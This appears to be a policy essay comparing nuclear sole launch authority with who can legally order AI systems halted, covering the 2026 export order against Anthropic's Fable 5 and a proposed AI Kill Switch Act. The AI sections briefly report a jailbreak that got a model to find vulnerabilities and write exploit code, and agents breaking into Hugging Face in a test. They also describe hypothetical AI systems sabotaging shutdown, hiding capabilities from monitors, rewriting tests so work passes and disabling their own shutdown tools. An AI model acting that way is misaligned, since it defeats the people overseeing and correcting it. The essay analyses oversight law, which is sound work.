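Another argument for sole authority is that it keeps the chain of command clear. Joint authority would still protect against rogue commanders, because the second official could block a launch but could not order one. Officers might be confused if the president ordered a strike and the vice president objected, but they would know to wait if the law plainly required both to agree.

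People sometimes feel, more vaguely, that such a grave decision needs a single decisive mind. Wellerstein traces this feeling to Plato's argument that a ship can have only one captain, and points out that Plato went on to conclude that only a dictator could run a state.

### What the Constitution allows

The constitutional case for sole authority rests on Article II, which makes the president commander in chief. Critics cite Article I, which gives Congress the power to declare war. Because a nuclear strike on a country at peace with the United States would start a war, they think Congress should decide.

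Singh finds support for presidential control of military operations in how the Constitution was drafted. The Articles of Confederation, the earlier agreement among the states, let Congress both make rules for the armed forces and direct their operations. The Constitution gave Congress only the first of these powers, which suggests that the framers wanted the president to direct operations. They also changed an early draft that would have let Congress "make" war, so that Congress could only "declare" it. On this reading, Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, as it did when George W. Bush's administration wanted to research a nuclear warhead that could penetrate the earth. It is much less clear that Congress can tell the president how to use weapons the military already has.

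The opposing view, held by the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash among others, is that Congress has complete power over the military and the president's command applies only where Congress has given no specific direction. A 2017 memorandum from the Congressional Research Service, which *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* quotes, found "no clear answer". The courts may never settle the question, because judges have been wary of disputes over war powers.

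Congress seems to have its strongest case for a say in the launch decision when a nuclear strike would begin a war. If Congress has already authorized the war, the choice of weapon looks more like part of a military operation, which the president directs. Singh doubts that Congress could share the launch decision in a way that is both constitutional and practical, but he thinks sole authority fits badly with the Constitution, whose framers did not want one person to be able to start a war.

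A law may also be unable to make the president get the agreement of a defense secretary, who works for the president. Whitlark adds that presidents have repeatedly found ways around Congress's war powers since 1945. If she is right, a new law would restrain a determined president less than its supporters hope, and it would also harm deterrence less than she fears.

### The judgment of one person

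Presidents can be ill, drunk or heavily medicated. Knight-Boyle mentions John F. Kennedy's strong pain medication, Richard Nixon's heavy drinking before he resigned, and Ronald Reagan's Alzheimer's diagnosis five years after he left office. But Wellerstein dislikes the usual picture of a "crazy president" who orders a launch out of nowhere, because mental illness is often subtle and methodical. He also worries about a sane president who overreacts in a crisis or listens to aggressive advisers, since officers would find those mistakes harder to recognize.

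The historical record is fairly reassuring. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the think tank CSIS, looks at how each president from Truman to Biden dealt with sole authority. The plans for total nuclear war generally horrified them, and they asked for smaller options. Many threatened to use nuclear weapons, but they tried to avoid using them. Still, fourteen presidents are too few to show how the next one will behave. They also consulted advisers, though they did not always follow the advice, so their restraint did not come from one person's judgment alone.

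The war with Iran drew attention back to the president's character. On April 7, 2026, Trump wrote, "A whole civilization will die tonight." *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), a guest article in the Los Angeles Times, quoted the remark. It described the conventional attack on Iran as poorly conceived, but noted that many officials had at least had to plan it in advance. A nuclear order could take minutes and would need only the president.

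A week earlier, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott had argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that Trump should be restrained because he shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead a person to unwise and indefensible nuclear use. Whitlark, writing during Trump's first term, had warned against changing the law in response to worries about one president. Her warning is a good reason not to design a rule around Trump, but a requirement for a second approval would also apply to his successors, and Slovic and McDermott's wider research concerns biases that many people share.

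A few weeks later, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) published their main experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. They asked 2,957 American adults to read an invented news story about a ground war between the United States and Iran. The United States was expected to win but to lose soldiers in doing so. Participants chose between continuing the ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. In most versions, the bomb would prevent all further American military deaths.

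Depending on which version participants read, the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 more American troops, and the bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. One version gave no figure for American deaths and mentioned political opposition to the war instead. Later in the survey, participants saw the ground war and both sizes of nuclear strike side by side and chose again.

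People, including those who opposed nuclear weapons, became more willing to use them as the expected number of American deaths rose. Even when only 100 troops were expected to die, there was significant support for a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians. Support was lower when the story gave no number of American deaths. It was higher when the strike would prevent all the expected American deaths. Saving 8,000 troops won more support when no others were at risk than when 12,000 others would die anyway.

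Slovic and colleagues report that people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians may accept it as a "lesser evil" when they compare it with one that would kill millions. Similarly, a shop can make its second most expensive wine seem reasonable by listing a very expensive one. A president chooses from a list of prepared strikes, so a dreadful option could make a slightly less dreadful one look moderate. A second official reading the same list could make the same mistake. That official would probably be more useful if asked first whether to use nuclear weapons at all, and only then which strike to choose.

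Participants with strongly punitive attitudes were more likely to support a strike, so a less punitive second person might refuse a strike that the president would approve. However, presidents tend to pick cabinet members who think as they do. The experiment also did not test the effect of adding a second person, since everyone decided alone. Its participants were ordinary people answering an online survey for a small payment, with no advisers and no responsibility for the result.

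McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists four biases that affect leaders' decisions. Two are overconfidence and the planning fallacy, which is expecting a plan to go more smoothly than such plans usually do. The illusion of validity makes people trust a prediction too much because the story behind it is coherent, and the prominence effect lets one striking consideration settle a complicated choice. She focuses mainly on authoritarian rulers, whose biases have more influence because these rulers face weaker institutional restraints. The same reasoning would apply to any decision that a democratic leader can make alone.

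Two other kinds of research come closer to the real situation. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation that puts a participant in the president's place during a reported missile attack, with only minutes to respond. They have also worked with Slovic and Post on a paper about how the available options affect a choice in a nuclear crisis, which Slovic (2026) lists as a manuscript in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. The simulation can show how time pressure affects one person's judgment. But it concerns a response to an attack, which most reformers would leave to the president, and the participant doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

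The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. He found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They played in teams, so his finding fits the idea that discussion encourages restraint, but it fits equally well with the idea that experienced officials are cautious. Only a comparison with lone players could distinguish between these explanations.

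Public opinion favors more people in the decision. *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*, by El Baz, describes a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. A survey by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found 62 percent. According to Kos and Gibbons, majorities want military leaders and Congress to have a greater role. These polls are good evidence that many people distrust the arrangement, but they can't show that another would work better. In the Iran experiments, after all, a substantial share of the public chose to use the bomb.

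### How pairs and groups decide

Power can make an individual's judgment worse. Robertson (2026) notes in *Why did the US enter this ill-conceived war?* that people tend to overestimate their control over events, and that powerful people do so more than others. A colleague who does not share this illusion could help, but only if they speak up and the leader listens.

Robertson also describes research from Carnegie Mellon University that found groups solved problems better when their members shared the talking time more equally and were good at reading emotions in other people's faces. A nuclear conference call would do badly on both counts, because one participant is the boss of the others and they might be unable to see one another.

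Groups can also make people more extreme. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" to describe how members of a close group can value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans. Other psychologists have found that people who lean the same way often lean further that way after they talk. A president and a defense secretary who both favored a strike might therefore feel surer of it after discussing it.

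The size of the group matters too. Wellerstein expects a small group to work more effectively but to be more vulnerable to groupthink. In a larger one, each member may leave the responsibility to the others. In 1975, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists proposed a committee of a dozen members of Congress. Such a committee would also take time to assemble, and Wellerstein thinks merely seeking its consent could set off an international crisis.

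A second official doesn't have to decide as part of a group, so this research is less damaging to joint authority than it may seem. The vice president could hear the facts separately and reach a view before learning what the president wanted. A refusal by the vice president would stop the strike even if their discussion had gone badly. Joint authority would add little protection if the second official got the facts from the president or depended on the president for a job.

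A second official would not always be more cautious than the president. Wellerstein cites a 1980s analysis which found that members of Congress are often more warlike than the president they serve with. Under joint authority, an aggressive second official could not order a strike alone, but could press a hesitant president to order one.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. On June 3, 1980, they again showed incoming missiles, this time because of a faulty chip, which caused another false alarm three days later.

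During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, got a call at about three in the morning. According to the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, Brzezinski's military assistant first told him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing.

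Several people stood between the faulty computer and President Carter, and they had time to check its warning against other sensors. This is evidence for having more than one person check a warning, but much weaker evidence for having more than one person decide on a launch, because Carter never faced that decision. If the error had lasted longer, a second official would have heard the same false report and might well have agreed to launch.

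Peters's bill would not have applied anyway, because it exempts launches on warning. Better sensors and more time would protect a president from a false alarm more reliably than a second signature. Wellerstein describes a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, for the United States to give up land-based missiles and any plans to launch on warning, and to keep forces that could survive an attack and respond later. Without pressure to fire within minutes, the president would have time to find out whether the attack was real.

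### Officers who doubt an order

Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a launch often say officers would stop a reckless president. In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked experts about this at the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976. Peter Feaver told the senators that a president cannot fire missiles by pressing a button, because other people have to carry out the order. They would have more reason to ask questions if the president contacted the military without any warning of an attack.

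General Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, said he would have questioned an order he thought unlawful and might have said he was not ready to proceed. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, suggested that a president faced with a reluctant commander could replace the commander or the defense secretary.

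The main weakness of relying on officers, as McKeon's answer shows, is that a determined president could replace anyone who refused. The guest contributor to the Los Angeles Times also doubts that a refusal would stop such a president. Dismissing officers would take time, and their replacements might refuse too, so the president might eventually give up. But each officer would have to take a personal risk by refusing, without knowing whether the next would also refuse.

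According to Kos and Gibbons, General John Hyten, who later held Kehler's post, said senior officers would respond to an illegal presidential order by offering legal ways to achieve the same aim. That could save many lives if the new plan hit a missile base instead of a city, but it would not help if the mistake was to use nuclear weapons at all. Lawyers have already checked the strikes on the president's list, so an officer who objected to a listed strike would usually have to argue that the circumstances made it unlawful.

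Wellerstein noticed that officials rarely used this legal argument before Trump became president. He also thinks it is hard to reconcile with civilian control of the military. Officers who could stop a launch would hold a veto that neither an election nor any law gave them, and if they could not stop one, the public should not rely on them to do so. He suspects that the habit of obeying civilians would make officers hesitate to stop a launch except in the most extreme cases.

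In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. Wellerstein accepts that an officer in a missile silo is the wrong person to judge the president's sanity, but asks who the right person is. He also asks anyone who finds the informal veto reassuring, "why not formalize it?"

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

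Senior officials have reportedly tried twice to impose a check on the president that the law did not provide. The better-known case is James Schlesinger's 1974 instruction that any emergency order from Nixon should go through him or Henry Kissinger. Whitlark cites it as an example of existing restraints on a president, but concedes that the officials who stepped in had "questionable legal authority".

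Despite the instruction, Nixon kept sole control of the weapons until he resigned, according to an Atlantic article reproduced by Magzter (2025). An officer who received a genuine order from Nixon would have had to choose between obeying the president and obeying the defense secretary. Nixon gave no such order, so nobody knows which the officer would have chosen.

The second episode followed the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. According to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described in Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021), General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called together senior officers from the National Military Command Center two days later. AlterNet's *Top military advisor secretly had defense officials take an oath blocking Trump* (2021), relaying CNN's account, reports that Milley told the officers to follow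 the procedure whatever anyone told them, and added, "And I'm part of that procedure." He then asked each officer to confirm that they understood. The book claims that he considered their answers an oath.

AlterNet's headline describes this as a block on any launch without Milley's approval, which is a stronger claim than his quoted words support. The book's account fits two interpretations. Milley may have meant only that officers should not skip the usual conference with the president, in which case he was insisting on consultation. Or the officers may have understood that they should wait for Milley's consent, which would have given him a veto.

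Milley later claimed only the first role. He wrote in his memorandum to Congress that presidential and Pentagon directives made him part of the process so that he could keep the president "fully informed". The memorandum is better evidence of his formal position than a secondhand account of a tense meeting. It is less useful for establishing what the officers thought he had told them, because he wrote it after the book had caused a political controversy.

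Critics thought Milley had gone too far. Outside the Beltway's *Milley's Soft Coup* calls his actions well-intentioned but illegal and dangerous. A more careful objection, from the political science site Good Authority, is that a president has to trust that the chairman's advice is impartial, and may stop listening to a chairman who seems to be working against him. Future military leaders might also treat the episode as a precedent, even if they lack good reasons for resisting a president.

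In both episodes, experienced officials saw a gap in the formal rules and felt they had to fill it themselves, but neither episode is evidence that their remedy would have worked. An informal check can also do harm even when nobody uses it, because a president who suspects one may start to avoid the advisers who could prevent a mistake. If a law named the second official in advance, the check would not depend on secret instructions, and the president would know about it from the first day in office.

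### How concentrated should the decision be?

Wellerstein suggests comparing these arrangements by following an order from the political leader to the crews and asking what each person along the way can do. Some people can start a launch, others have to confirm it and can therefore stop it, and the rest only pass the order on, though they might disobey. The American defense secretary only gives advice, and a determined president could bypass the secretary.

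He places a required second approval between two older ideas, positive and negative control. Positive control means that the authorized person can order the use of the weapons, and negative control means that nobody else can use them without authority. A second approval would extend negative control to the president, who could still start the launch process but not finish it alone.

The framework also shows how a check can disappear while the rule stays the same, as apparently happened in China when one man headed both committees. Israel has apparently dealt with this problem by having another minister take over the second role when the prime minister is also defense minister, which has often been the case. An American law would need a similar provision.

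Wellerstein doesn't think the requirement for a second approval should necessarily be limited to first use. He imagines terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb, or a hostile state firing a single missile that fails in mid-air. Under most of the proposals, the president could then respond alone with as many weapons as he liked. But the country wouldn't have to respond within minutes in either case, and it might take weeks to establish who was responsible for a terrorist attack. It may therefore be better to require a second approval whenever a second person has time to think, regardless of who used nuclear weapons first.

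He does not choose who the second official should be. He sees serious problems with giving a military officer the veto, because this would undermine civilian control, and he thinks Congress would be too slow and too unlikely to agree. He sees fewer difficulties with a second civilian, but wants more research on how small groups behave before anyone settles the number of people. He is more definite about the present system. He thinks it is dangerous to leave the decision to one person, "whoever the person may be", and overly optimistic to expect good judgment further down the chain of command to prevent a disaster.

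## Who can order AI systems to stop today?

No US official has clear legal power to halt AI across the country. Several statutes would let the president or a cabinet member interrupt part of it, but Congress wrote them for other purposes, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreign armies or controlling communications in wartime. The Commerce Department used one of these statutes in June 2026, when it invoked export controls, the rules on what technology may go to foreigners, against AI models already in public use. Two of the world's most capable models went offline for 18 days.

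### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they worded their requests so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

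The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened after the government learned of Amazon's report. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

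At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either of two AI models without a license. The ban applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

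Lutnick had not told Anthropic to switch the models off, and Americans could lawfully have kept using them. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone. A limited order can therefore lead to a complete shutdown if the company cannot apply it selectively.

Lutnick seems to have needed nobody else's agreement. He may have had the White House's approval, since Sacks described the dispute as one between Anthropic and the administration, but officials have not published an account of whom he consulted. Anthropic had been discussing AI security with the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and Commerce since about late April, but those talks concerned a separate executive order and don't show that any of these offices had a say in the letter. Trump could have overruled the order at any time, since a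 president can dismiss a commerce secretary at will.

The evidence behind the order looks weak, though most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If this is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable went offline. Sacks described a much more serious danger, saying the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. The government has not published evidence for that. It also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, which is hard to explain if the danger was as serious as Sacks claimed.

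The order ended through negotiation. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Lutnick's conditions were apparently "the price of getting back online". A company losing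 customers every day has a strong reason to accept conditions that no statute requires.

### Is using a model an export?

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework for the order was at least plausible. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce had often sent such letters to block sales of chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

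What counts as the export is much less certain. The clearest candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that someone would need to run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect few people besides foreign employees. Another candidate is the model's answers, because export rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might qualify, but most answers would not. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

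Commerce could also claim that access to the model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code.

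The department's best reply may be that foreign developers can use distillation, which means questioning a model millions of times and training their own on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from a finished program, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover finished programs. The essay also points out that Lutnick restricted people from every foreign country, although the rule he cited concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China.

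The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the urgency for a court to settle these questions.

### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein's larger objection would remain even if a court upheld the order. He calls Lutnick's letter "standardless" because the government acted on disputed facts without an established test for when a model is too dangerous to leave online. He argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure. A president who orders a nuclear strike at least has a list of options that lawyers have checked, while Lutnick had no comparable rules for judging an AI model. Before the letter arrived, Anthropic also had no such rules for judging whether it was complying with the law.

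The Cato Institute similarly objects that the rule of law requires people to know the rules in time to follow them. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that required no licensing or advance approval, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes. Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that it was free to release Fable.

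Sacks defended the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A more general defense doesn't depend on his version of events. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that Commerce may have no option but private orders to individual companies if there are no broader safety rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly blames the lack of a trusted process for assessing models and of proportionate remedies when officials find a problem. If a jailbreak did put a working cyber weapon in the public's hands, waiting months for Congress to write a standard would be absurd.

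This defense justifies acting quickly, but not withholding the reasons. Lutnick could have told Anthropic what the danger was and what it had to do to get the models back, and this would have delayed the order by no more than a few hours. Anthropic doesn't object to the government having such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism.

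Export controls would also be a poor way to halt AI nationwide. They restrict what goes to foreigners, so they offer no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model with American staff. They would have done little to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was running those agents itself in a test, and an order to cut off its foreign customers would not have ended the test.

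### Emergency powers written for other dangers

Three older statutes might cover some of what export controls don't. None of the four laws in this table requires the president to get a second official's agreement.

| Law | Who decides | Must anyone else agree? | What an order might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce, under the president | No | Foreigners' access to a model |
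| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, after declaring a national emergency | No, but the president must consult Congress when possible | Transactions in which foreigners have an interest |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president, after a proclamation | No | Communications networks |
| Defense Production Act | The president, or a department acting for the president | Not under the statute | Use of particular facilities or materials |

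The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, applies to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. A president could invoke it against a foreign group misusing an American model, but would struggle to apply it to an American laboratory that had lost control of its own agents. Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis than export controls for the June order, partly because it bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Its one advantage is that the Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services in its sanctions on Russia. The president would have to consult Congress first "in every possible instance", but would not need its approval.

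Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to the popular idea of an internet kill switch. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president may close "any facility or station for wire communication". For radio, proclaiming another kind of national emergency is enough. A president could have made the war proclamation during the war with Iran, even if the danger from AI was unrelated.

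It is doubtful whether a data center counts as a facility for wire communication. The act's definition includes services incidental to sending messages, which might cover a center that answers customers' questions, but a center that trains a model mainly does calculations. The president might have better grounds for closing the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Closing them could keep AI agents from reaching new targets while leaving them running inside the center. It would also cut off every other business that used the same cables.

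Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for defense. The act lets the president direct how companies use materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. Regulations under the act allow the Commerce Department to tell a company to stop or reduce production of an item, which sounds similar to a halt order. A president could perhaps use the act to take over a data center's computing power for military work, which would interrupt whatever was running there. It would be harder to argue that the act lets a president stop a product simply because it is dangerous. Joe Biden used another part of the act in 2023 to make AI developers report to the government, and Donald Trump revoked that order in 2025. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

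A 2012 executive order sets something close to a concurrence rule for departments using the act's power to direct resources. They can use it only for programs that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has approved in writing as necessary or appropriate for national defense. Commerce would therefore probably need another department's approval to direct an AI company this way. The president could remove the requirement with a new order, so it restrains the departments more than it restrains the president.

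### Testing, the September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Since June the government has gained more influence over AI companies but no clear power to halt them. Trump's executive order of June 2 asked developers to let federal agencies examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the rules for these tests by early August but kept them confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Just Security reports that the National Security Agency can use a secret procedure to decide which models the arrangement covers.

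Participation in the tests is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress argues that the Fable order turned them into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted on June 26 that the company appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American firms because the government had asked. Officials can make such a request without a statute, and a developer that had just seen Anthropic lose two models would think hard before refusing. But a request depends on the company's cooperation, and nobody outside the government knows who must approve one.

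The White House accord of September 29 gives officials no power to halt AI. Trump signed it with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, who promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, signing was voluntary and the agreement seems to have no legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says such promises can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, so a company that broke them might find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit. Trump also signed an executive order that day telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it imposes no duties on private companies.

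On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to coordinate federal work on AI and report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter calls for recommendations on how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. Trump has not said that the group will have powers of its own.

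Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the force's members, so a president facing an AI emergency might well ask the group for advice. But a binding order would still have to come from the president or from a department with statutory authority.

Whoever ordered an AI model to be halted would also need someone to judge how dangerous it was. The obvious candidate is the small Commerce Department center that tests AI models, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Supporters of the change think it could give the center more influence. Critics fear that the White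 House could alter or suppress the center's findings. If that happened, an official deciding whether to order a halt might never see the evidence for one.

Commerce extended its export controls again on November 16, to cover foreigners who use advanced American chips remotely through overseas data centers. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy. The rule gives Commerce more control over foreign developers, but it does not settle whether using a model is an export, and it does not help Commerce stop an American developer at home.

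The November elections may change who can order AI systems to stop, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A new group of House members plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, but only by assessing the cause and informing Congress. Bills to create a halt power were still proposals at the start of December.

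### How the European Commission would decide

The European Union has a clearer power to stop AI systems than the United States, and it gives that power to a group, the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

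A case would normally start in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a model. The office can demand documents from the developer and, after consulting a board of representatives from the member countries, test the model itself. The Commission may then discuss remedies with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. If that fails, the Commission can order a restriction. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, though the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

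The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country. It formally decides by majority, so at least 14 must agree, although the commissioners usually settle matters without a vote. They can also approve a draft in writing, without meeting, if nobody objects by a deadline, and they can authorize one commissioner to take routine measures on behalf of all. Restricting a major model would hardly be routine, so a single commissioner probably could not order it alone.

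An American company in Anthropic's position would be much better protected under this procedure. It would know the legal test and the reasons for the order, and would usually have a chance to respond before losing its customers. But these steps could take weeks, and even an urgent decision would need the commissioners' approval. The power also covers only models available in the EU, so the Commission could not use it to shut down a test inside an American laboratory, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

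## Whom would the new bills let order a halt?

The leading bill in Congress would let one cabinet member, the secretary of homeland security, order an AI company to shut down a system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House on July 23. The secretary would have to consult two other officials first but could disregard their advice. Other proposals would leave the decision with the companies, give it to the commerce secretary, or have Congress impose a pause itself.

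### The homeland security secretary's power

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks from attack. The agency is part of the secretary's department, so its director would be a subordinate with no veto.

Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. The secretary would not need their agreement, so the order would be valid even if both said the evidence was thin. In the terms of the nuclear debate, the secretary would hold sole authority with a duty of consultation.

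The bill names no substitute for an adviser who can't be reached and makes no exception for emergencies. If the secretary ordered a halt after consulting only one of the two advisers, the company might therefore have an argument against the order in court. Drafters could avoid this by requiring consultation "where possible", as the law on emergency economic powers does for consulting Congress.

The bill gives the president no role, but the president may still hold the real decision. A president can dismiss a homeland security secretary at any time, and could use that threat either to get a halt order or to prevent one. Donald Trump seems more likely to prevent one. On September 14 he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A secretary who wanted to shut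 down a leading company's main product would know that the president might reverse the order and replace them.

### Which companies, and after what kind of incident

The bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at ordinary cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so the official who orders halts would also have some say over which companies are subject to them.

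An order would be lawful only if a "covered incident" had occurred. A system could cause one by sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, or by hiding a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it. Unintended behavior would also count if it killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in economic damage. The remaining kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

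This last definition is very broad, because it doesn't require any harm. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to fix software until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. On a literal reading, the agent has pursued an unintended goal. The secretary could not lawfully shut down the whole model over this, because the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. But an official who wanted to act against a company would probably find an incident that fits the definition.

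Some of the bill's supporters describe it as more preventive than it is. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only as something the secretary should consider when setting rules for companies' own shutdown tools. His group's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* summarizes the bill more accurately, describing an order that comes after a serious incident. The secretary could still sometimes act before anyone was hurt, for instance after discovering that a model had been hiding its abilities from its monitors.

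The order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut the system down completely. Companies might also have to be able to slow a system, disable one of its capabilities or switch customers to an earlier version. Stopping a training run is not among the listed actions. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could argue that an order to stop training was proportionate, but the company could reply that Congress was thinking of systems already in use.

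The bill would let the secretary give orders only to "the covered entity at issue", meaning the company whose system was involved in the incident, so it would not allow a nationwide halt. If one company's agents discovered a way to disable their own shutdown tools, officials might reasonably fear that other companies' agents would soon do the same, but they could not give orders to another company until it had an incident of its own.

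### After the order

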